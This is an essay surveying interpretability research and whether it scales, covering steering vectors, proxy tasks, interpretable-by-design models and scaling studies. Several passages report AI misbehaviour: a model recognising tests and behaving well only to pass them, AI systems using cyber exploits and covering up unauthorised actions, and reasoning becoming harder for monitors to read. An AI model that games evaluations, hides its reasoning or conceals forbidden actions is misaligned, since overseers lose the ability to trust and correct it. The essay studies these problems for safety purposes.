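Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience, calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. A 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in parts of the network with random values, so those maps could hardly be showing what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers studying BERT, an early language model, found a convincing pattern in the sentences that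 most activated a single neuron. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

The example most relevant to scaling is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components involved in one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components explained less of the model's performance.

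The failure of saliency maps is little evidence against circuit analysis, because a saliency map doesn't describe a mechanism. The Chinchilla study does count against circuit analysis, although it used the tools of 2023. Two years later, reading a successful attribution graph took hours rather than months, though each graph explained only one prompt.

Potts thinks critics overlook interpretability's successes. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a record-setting image classifier by using a method that attributes decisions to parts of an image. More recently, researchers improved vision transformers by adding "register" tokens, which carry no part of the image and serve as scratch space. Both examples improved performance, though, and Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly ask whether interpretability makes AI safer.

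### Reading and steering representations

Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more effort into representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers begin with a property they care about, such as honesty. In a simple version of the method, they record the residual stream h while a model gives honest answers and again while it gives dishonest ones, then subtract one average from the other:

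v = mean(h, honest) − mean(h, dishonest)

They can measure how far a new activation points along v, or they can add a multiple of v to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model more honest, and a negative α less so. This does not require knowing which components compute honesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they have used such methods to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove knowledge that people could misuse.

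However, v captures everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the honest answers happened to be shorter, v would partly measure length. A commenter on the essay objected that the method also assumes a concept has the same direction in every context. The commenter suspects this assumption fails in ambiguous situations and when goals conflict, which is where interpretability is most needed.

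Hendrycks and Hiscott defend their approach by noting that removing an entire layer often changes a model's behaviour little. They conclude that studying components in isolation is much less informative than studying how they are organised. The remaining components may instead be compensating, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. A researcher who knew only the overall pattern would not see this compensation.

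The two approaches may also be closer than the essay implies. Another reader described experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of the 15 features the reader examined, 13 had almost no effect when removed individually. Three groups of features that tended to be active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is one small experiment, but a group of features found from the bottom up looks a lot like a representation found from the top down.

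### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". It now tries to solve problems that stand between present systems and safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work people can.

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a vector for evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations (the steering equation above with a negative α). The rate then rose to about 8 per cent.

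They did this without knowing how the model recognises a test. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and may have had other effects, so 8 per cent shouldn't be taken as the rate in ordinary use. But it did show that the zero was misleading, which was the urgent thing to find out.

The team was also disappointed by its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that nobody knew how to interpret them. It was unclear, for instance, whether cutting the reconstruction error from 20 to 15 per cent would help a safety check catch a lie that it used to miss. The researchers learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were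 often poor.

Nanda's team says that ambitious reverse engineering should continue, and doesn't think its previous goal is impossible. Its claim is about where an additional researcher would do the most good. In the comments, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for not changing course quietly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The change supports Hendrycks only in part, since the team still values work on mechanisms and has dropped only the requirement that explanations be nearly complete.

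### How proxy tasks measure progress

A proxy task stands in for a goal that researchers can't yet measure, and gives them something on which they can measure success now. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

If the goal is to extract information that a future model hides, researchers can't measure their success directly, because they don't know what such a model would be hiding. They can instead train a model to keep a particular secret, give it to colleagues who don't know the secret, and count how often the colleagues discover it. A companion post by Google DeepMind's team cites such work, including models that one group has released for others to practise on.

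Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning, steering it, or training a probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from activations), and design something more complicated only if these fail. The team also leaves room for projects that start from curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit and ending with a proxy task to check whether the insight is useful. It keeps much of the older programme's style, including searching for unexpected structure inside models and trying to disprove the first explanation that seems to fit. The team says the result is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but considers the label unimportant.

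A method that finds secrets researchers have planted in a model could still miss real ones, because a secret added in a short burst of training may leave clearer traces than one the model acquires over months.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes a different objection, that the scoring system rewards the wrong research. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, and under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with methods that use only the model's text. Projects survive if they beat these simpler methods, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly asks whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Such comparisons are weak evidence, because we don't remember the curious people whose work led nowhere. Still, a field that funded only work with measurable near-term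 benefits would probably miss some discoveries. The DeepMind researchers don't propose that everyone adopt their approach.

### What incomplete evidence can establish

Nanda had already given up on guarantees earlier in 2025. *Reverse engineering*, a chapter of a 2025 review of AI safety research, lists his *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* among the critiques of the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that year for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the "complexities and messiness" of models rule out the robust guarantees that some people want.

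Nanda still thinks the work is worth doing, because a safety case can combine several unreliable checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in five, and a check of the model's internals misses one in two. If the two checks fail independently, they both miss one in ten. If the models that fool the tests also tend to fool the internal check, both could miss as many as one in five. A weak check is therefore valuable if it fails for different reasons from the others, and Google DeepMind's team gives this as a main reason for using internals.

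The companion post turns this into a rule about which questions to ask. If a model introduces a security flaw into code that monitors other AI systems, it might have done so deliberately or out of confusion. Investigators can look for evidence about that one action without knowing everything else about the model. The team calls this "narrow incrimination", and it takes only one good piece of evidence to find a malicious plan. They contrast it with "universal exoneration", which would mean showing that the model never acts maliciously.

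### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team once had the larger aim. In a 2021 paper quoted by testingthewaters, Anthropic researchers compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this work might even help people anticipate safety problems in future models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the research of that time as laying a foundation, with superposition as the main problem to solve.

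On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team previously aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models' thinking at different levels of abstraction, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

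The short horizon is understandable because models change so quickly that an explanation of one may be out of date by the time it is finished.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that there are now real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find the cause, investigators need to know what the model was thinking when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. A transcript won't show all of this if the model was hiding something. Another reason is that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and the team wants to predict such results before training.

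### The loss of written reasoning

Lindsey's remaining reason concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before answering. Developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions, and it is useful for this partly because models need it to solve hard problems. A model with 64 layers can pass a calculation through at most 64 layers before it outputs a token. It can then read that token and continue, so writing a thousand tokens allows up to 64,000 layers in sequence.

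A more capable model can do more before it writes anything, which leaves less of its reasoning for a monitor to read. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2's improved ability to solve problems silently, and OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons show that reasoning has become harder to monitor at two companies, but they don't isolate the effect of scaling, because developers also changed other things between models.

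Written reasoning can also be hard to interpret, even while models still produce it, because it may run to thousands of tokens and most tracing methods explain only one token at a time. Google DeepMind's team describes a way to find the steps that matter. Researchers restart the reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often the model gets the right answer. If the model succeeds in 60 of the runs that start before the sentence and 80 of those that start after it, the sentence appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. This method identifies important sentences but doesn't explain how the network produced them.

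The team also thinks that developers will probably move to models that reason in vectors, because a vector can carry much more information than a word. Monitors would then have no text to read and would need a way to translate the vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method of putting activations into words is a step towards this. The descriptions become more informative as training proceeds, but training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the describing model may invent the thoughts the monitor is looking for.

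Scaling has therefore made research on internals more urgent while shifting it away from its original goal of completely explaining models' algorithms. When models wrote out most of their reasoning and could do little harm, researchers could spend years studying how one of them adds two numbers. Developers now need to find out what reasoning a model leaves unwritten, in time to act on it, and they may be able to do this without knowing the algorithm that produced it.

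### The defence of the ambitious goal

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that this shift gives up the most valuable part of the research. He was giving a personal view. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by having it print messages at a few points, each a small and possibly misleading clue. A proper debugger shows the programmer everything that is happening and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

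Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current systems, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of foreseeing when it will stop working. He compares a fix that nobody understands to changing a program's settings at random until it runs again. For example, subtracting the evaluation-awareness vector worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but without knowing how the model uses that vector, researchers can't say whether the same subtraction would work on a model that represents tests differently.

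Gao agrees that a field needs measurements, and thinks ambitious research has good ones. Researchers can simulate a feature's activations from its description, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. They can also test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input when the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress, but it could also be a sign that the goal is far away.

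Gao also sees signs of progress. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for names in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and under a harder test. Both teams replaced the rest of the network with averages, but those used by Wang and colleagues still carried the information that a name was due. Gao's team averaged over the whole training text, so the circuit had to supply that information itself. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gao's team trained new models to be simple inside, while Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing one.

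The most searching reply comes from a commenter who thinks full understanding is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because the model contains too much detail about the world. Having plenty of time for each question doesn't help, because a perfect answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn it. Gao's side could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, but the commenter sees little reason to call that goal ambitious. The commenter still likes most of the research Gao recommends and expects much of it to remain useful for future systems. Another commenter, a mathematician, wonders whether researchers might find a good explanation for each region of possible inputs without finding one that covers all inputs.

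That possibility matters because researchers want mechanisms mainly to predict what a network will do on untested inputs. A proxy task shows only how a method performed on the cases researchers tried, whereas even an incomplete explanation of a mechanism can support predictions about new cases. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted one kind of mistake from their partial circuit, but they could not have used it to rule out other kinds of mistakes by GPT-2. There is no obvious substitute for Gao's goal when researchers need that kind of assurance.

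Some defenders of complete explanation think it would also give developers a better option than training a model against a detector, which the model may learn to evade. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that people who understood the cause of bad behaviour could correct it at the source. The commenter considers an approach promising if it might lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, whereas Lindsey's team has chosen a horizon of at most 18 months. People who agree about what a full explanation would offer can still disagree about whether to work on it, depending on how long they think they have.

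## The view that models should be built to be interpretable

Gao's team found small circuits partly because it trained new models to be simple inside. Some researchers think developers in general should train networks that people can understand from the start, rather than search for a network's algorithm after training it.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this view in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again.

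Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for nine defendants in ten, it is wrong about the model's prediction for the tenth, who has no way of knowing. An explanation can also match most predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model used race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin pointed out that COMPAS might instead use age and criminal history in a way that a linear model can't reproduce.

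Developers accept black boxes partly because they assume that an interpretable model would be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. She cites a three-rule model that predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than 130 factors. Rudin thinks this is because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Finding a simple one can take more computing and expert effort.

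COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time, so the data may contain little for a complicated model to exploit. Text contains far more structure, and language models keep improving as they gain parameters. Rudin's evidence therefore doesn't settle whether making a language model interpretable reduces its accuracy. That has to be measured, and two groups have tried, with very different designs. Barez and colleagues list several other designs, including training with sparse features and with sparse attention.

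### Putting named concepts before the output

Julius Adebayo, the chief executive of the startup Guide Labs, applies Rudin's conclusion to large AI systems. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) writes that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer and understand. Guide Labs announced its alternative in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), writing as the Guide Labs team, gave the full account in August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company has a product that depends on the result, a platform powered by Steerling that Plant and Guo (2026) launched in *Introducing Clarity* and that is open only by invitation for now.

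Madsen and colleagues use Rudin's point about equally good models to argue against reverse engineering. If training could have produced many different networks with the same performance, even a perfect explanation describes only the one it produced. They fix a vocabulary of concepts before training, so that every run has to use it.

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, where most language models write one token after another. Its 32 layers are those of a transformer, and the new part, the concept module, comes between the last layer and the output weights. The module splits the last layer's vector, h, into three:

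h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from a library of 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has a direction, K_i, and the module gives it an activation, k_i, between 0 and 1. k̂ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its activation. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the network learns on its own. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

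The output weights are linear, so the logit of a token y is a sum of three contributions, where W_y stands for that token's output weights:

logit(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose a "football" concept has an activation of 0.9 and its direction adds 2.0 per unit to the logit of "penalty", so it contributes 1.8. If "contract law" contributes 0.1, the unknown concepts 0.9 and the residual 0.4, the logit is 3.2. Removing "football" while holding the other parts fixed would lower the logit by exactly 1.8. Such effects are part of the calculation that produces the model's answer, whereas an attribution graph has to estimate them through a replacement model.

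AI generated most of the names. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, had a language model tag each one, and grouped the tags into the library. It then trained a classifier to label all 11 billion passages in the training text. During training, one penalty pushes the module's activations towards these labels. Two others push the unknown concepts to capture what the named ones miss without duplicating them. The researchers asked people to rate possible names for 34 of the concepts, using lists of words typical of each. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This result is encouraging, but the test covered about one concept in a thousand.

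### Ways around the concepts

The three parts always add up to h, so the output weights receive the same input as they would without the module. Anything the layers have computed, named or not, can still affect the answer through the residual.

Madsen and colleagues tested a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without this bypass. Its loss was well above that of the same model with a residual, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, was about 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. This is the clearest measurement in their work of how much interpretability reduces performance, and the reduction is large when every prediction has to pass through concepts. They kept the residual but dropped it at random during training to discourage the network from relying on it.

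A score called concept contribution measures how much of a prediction goes through the module. It adds the sizes of the named and unknown contributions and divides by the total including the residual. In the "penalty" example that is 2.8 / 3.2, or 87.5 per cent, almost the same as Steerling's average of 87.6. But the score would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 2.7, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts.

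A name can also be incomplete, since a direction labelled "sports" might carry information about gender as well, which would make the label misleading even if the arithmetic were exact. A stronger objection, from a LessWrong thread about the model, *Steerling-8B*, is that training a network to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. This is the danger Amodei described for models trained to pass a scan. The objection fails at the final step, because the concepts' contributions are part of the logit, but it is more persuasive about the 32 layers before that. When the researchers added concepts' directions to the vectors in earlier layers, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the directions were added. The researchers had to train the model further to make it respond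 better.

Even accurate names would not explain how the model computes its answer. On "17 + 25 =", the module might show that an "arithmetic" concept raised the logit of "42", but that concept would presumably raise the logits of many other numbers too. The addition would have happened in the layers below, which the module doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues accept this, calling their guarantee targeted, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

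### Four metrics and their forecasts

Madsen and colleagues use concept contribution and three other metrics to assess whether interpretability improves with scale. Concept loss is the module's error in predicting which named concepts a passage contains. Independence loss measures how much the named and unknown parts vary together. For known concept alignment, an AI judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes fit the concept's name.

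All four improved with compute in the smaller models. The researchers fitted curves to those results and used the curves to forecast Steerling's scores, once from compute alone and once from parameters and tokens as separate inputs.

| Metric | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
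| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the forecasts are close. Madsen and colleagues say that independence loss turned out better than predicted, which is true only of the forecast from compute. The other method fits the small models better, and Steerling's independence loss is two and a half times what that method predicts.

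The near-perfect forecast for concept loss is less informative than it looks, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. Suppose a typical passage contains 10 of the 33,732 concepts. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, would already have a concept loss of about 0.0027. The alignment score may also be misleading, because the language model that judges it, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote the original tags and may repeat its own mistakes.

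### Does the cost stay fixed?

To measure how much the module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained both left-to-right and diffusion models, with and without it, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each kind of model, they found the lowest loss at each of four compute budgets. In the left-to-right models, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 12.9 per cent without the module and 14.9 per cent with it. The diffusion models showed a similar pattern. Taken literally, these results mean that interpretability reduces performance less at larger scales.

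The researchers don't take it literally. Every model includes the same concept library, which makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest model's parameters and 4 per cent of Steerling's. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and exaggerates the later improvement. The researchers conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty.

The evidence that the module's penalty is "fixed" covers a narrow range of compute. The experiments are described as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the small models with the module span only a factor of 31, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The range reaches three orders only with Steerling included, at 7.6 × 10²² FLOP. The models without the module stop at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the two groups overlap across only a tenfold range. Nobody trained a version of Steerling without the module to measure the penalty at 8 billion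 parameters.

Steerling did allow a different test. The fitted scaling law predicted a loss of 2.61, and the model reached 2.72. A simple power law would have predicted 2.25, so the fuller formula did much better. This shows that models with the module improve fairly predictably, but it says nothing about how an ordinary model would have done. It is also hard to call a miss of 0.11 small when, in the corrected Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.088. (Diffusion models estimate their loss differently, so the comparison is rough.)

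The fitted value of E, the scaling law's floor, also points to a problem. Adding the module shouldn't change E, because the text is the same, but for the left-to-right models the fit gives 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it. The uncertainty ranges barely overlap, and I take the difference as a sign that the small models' results don't determine the curve precisely.

Ability tests don't isolate the effect of building a model to be interpretable either. Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, about 11 per cent below the mean of six open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, which could explain the whole gap. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, 26 per cent below the mean of five comparable models. Differences in data and later training could explain some of that gap.

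The full run also had problems that did not appear in the small ones. In a small test, the researchers had slightly preferred a schedule that hid more of the text as training went on. At full scale, Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, which they attributed to the schedule. In the final third of the run, the named and unknown concepts also began to carry overlapping information. Further training with a different schedule and more suitable data raised the MMLU score from about 30 to 46 per cent. Anyone forecasting a fixed penalty at the frontier has to allow for unexpected problems like these.

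The module may not stay small. Madsen and colleagues calculate that with the present library it would be less than 1 per cent of a frontier model, but they hope to reach millions of concepts. Steerling uses two vectors of 4,096 numbers for each named concept. A million named concepts stored this way would need 8.2 billion parameters, about as many as the rest of the model has.

### Removing most of the connections

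Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the layers themselves readable. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a web of connections that nobody can easily decipher. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the group removed most of these connections while training small transformers on Python code.

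After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. Zeroed weights still received updates, so a connection could return if its weight grew large enough to displace another. When each neuron has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread one concept across many parts of the network.

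To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. They replaced the activation of every other part with its mean. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts. They averaged sizes across tasks with a geometric mean, so that one very large circuit wouldn't dominate. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges average 100 instead of 505.

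Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers deleted a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the circuit's task collapsed.

One circuit determines whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has nine edges, and its algorithm can be described in full. An early neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

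Another circuit shows why such a description is useful. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so understanding this circuit also revealed a weakness in ordinary networks.

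They studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests individual weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. Excluding the zeros matters because, in a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, counting them as explained would make the model seem almost fully explained without any analysis.

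### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, because chips multiply full matrices efficiently and scattered zeros barely speed them up. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a company that built sparse models would fall just under three years behind its competitors if they needed 100 times the compute, and a little over four years behind if they needed 1,000 times.

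Gao and colleagues expect to reduce some of this inefficiency, but they write that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. OpenAI makes its money from dense models, so it has no obvious commercial reason to oversell the method. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Less inefficient design changes may help, as Cammarata's did in an image classifier, though nobody has shown that they would expose whole algorithms in a language model.

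The team's more practical idea is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest using this method to study a narrow but important behaviour such as deception, which would avoid the expense of explaining everything a frontier model does.

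A bridged model would be a second model used to explain the first, which is the arrangement Rudin objected to. It could match the dense model's answers about deception while computing them differently, and researchers would have to test for that, as they do with transcoders. A model that is readable by design avoids this problem only if people use it in place of the dense model, and current models with readable algorithms are far too weak to replace the systems that cause concern.

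## Whether larger models are harder to explain

Understanding the strongest systems still requires explaining ordinary networks, which keep growing. Most researchers expect larger networks to be harder to explain. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small. The number of possible links between heads in different layers rises much faster, from about 9,500 to 12.9 million. A larger network also has room for more redundancy, like the backup heads that hid the effect of ablation in GPT-2 small, and it can spread a computation over more components. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the complexity of potential circuits grows exponentially, which would put frontier models beyond the reach of current methods.

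Potential circuits are not necessarily the ones a model uses, though, and there is a reasonable argument that larger models could be easier to explain. If neurons are polysemantic because a network has more features than neurons, a network with more neurons can represent more features with a separate neuron for each. Cammarata's larger image classifiers had more specialised neurons, and the interpretability metrics of Madsen and colleagues improved with compute, though in models designed to be interpretable. But larger networks also learn more features, so the argument works only if the number of neurons grows faster than the number of features.

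### Human tests on nine vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used human participants to test whether scale makes vision models easier to interpret. They compared nine image-recognition networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network. A unit is a neuron or a group of neurons that detects the same pattern across the image.

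For each unit, a crowd worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The worker then saw two new images and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Thirty people judged each unit, and about 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neither the size of the network nor the size of its dataset made a practical difference. People did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

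The 80 per cent is generous, because the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply in both networks they tested. People who could recognise what activated a unit most strongly often couldn't predict its milder responses.

The largest of the nine networks is only 13 times the size of the smallest. The networks also differ in design, so a newer design that was harder to interpret could have offset a benefit from size. The study is still evidence against the idea that scaling alone makes units easier to interpret, though it gives no sign that scaling makes them harder to interpret.

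Larger networks take more work to explain even if each unit stays equally hard to interpret, because they have more units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B would cost $5.9 million.

### Circuit analysis on a 70-billion-parameter model

Labelling single units is easier than explaining how they work together. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried to trace a circuit in Chinchilla. Hendrycks and Hiscott count this DeepMind study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, against mechanistic work.

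The researchers chose the skill of answering multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the right answer. Chinchilla picked the right letter on 68 per cent of questions from MMLU. Versions with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters got 26 and 25 per cent, about the same as guessing. When the researchers scored the 7-billion-parameter model on the text of the answers instead, it reached 32 per cent, so it could identify some right answers that it couldn't match to a letter. Nobody could have studied this skill in the smaller models, because they didn't have it.

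The important components were fairly easy to find. If the final rescaling step is held fixed, a transformer's logits are a sum of contributions from every head and MLP, so a single run shows how much each component adds directly to the correct letter's logit. Researchers don't have to patch all 5,200 components one at a time. In this case 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80 per cent of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from a question whose answer was, say, C into a run on a question whose answer was A, the model mostly answered C.

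Those 45 components are under 1 per cent of Chinchilla's total, whereas the circuit for names in GPT-2 small used 18 per cent of the heads. The comparison is loose, since the 45 are only the last stage of a longer computation. Still, this stage used only a small part of a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small.

The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Earlier heads collect information from the text of the right answer and pass it to the end of the prompt, where it shapes the "correct letter" heads' queries. These heads tell the labels apart using queries and keys that Lieberum and colleagues could compress to three dimensions without hurting performance. In one such head, the keys for A, B, C and D lie near the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right answer.

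The meaning of these directions was harder to determine. The researchers guessed that they stand for "nth item in a list". The compressed heads supported this guess by working just as well when the punctuation between answers was changed or the introductory sentence was removed. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The directions apparently encode a mixture of position in the list and the particular letters.

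The analysis left much unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team could not satisfactorily explain why. They treated each MLP as a single block and did not investigate how Chinchilla determines which answer is right.

Most of these gaps also appeared in the GPT-2 work, which left out the MLPs too and produced a circuit that failed some tests. The larger model took more labour, and the researchers stress how much of it they had to do by hand, but its size did not obviously add a new kind of obstacle. We can't tell from the study how much harder Chinchilla was to explain than a small model would have been, because no small model could do the same task.

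### A smaller share of a larger number

The most direct evidence about size comes from inneratom-ai, which in November 2026 ran a version of Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed active on each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent, the rise in Goodfire's experiment.

In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number needed still rises about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million. For the number needed to stay at 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1 per cent.

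The same thing happens in all four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons among experts:

| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
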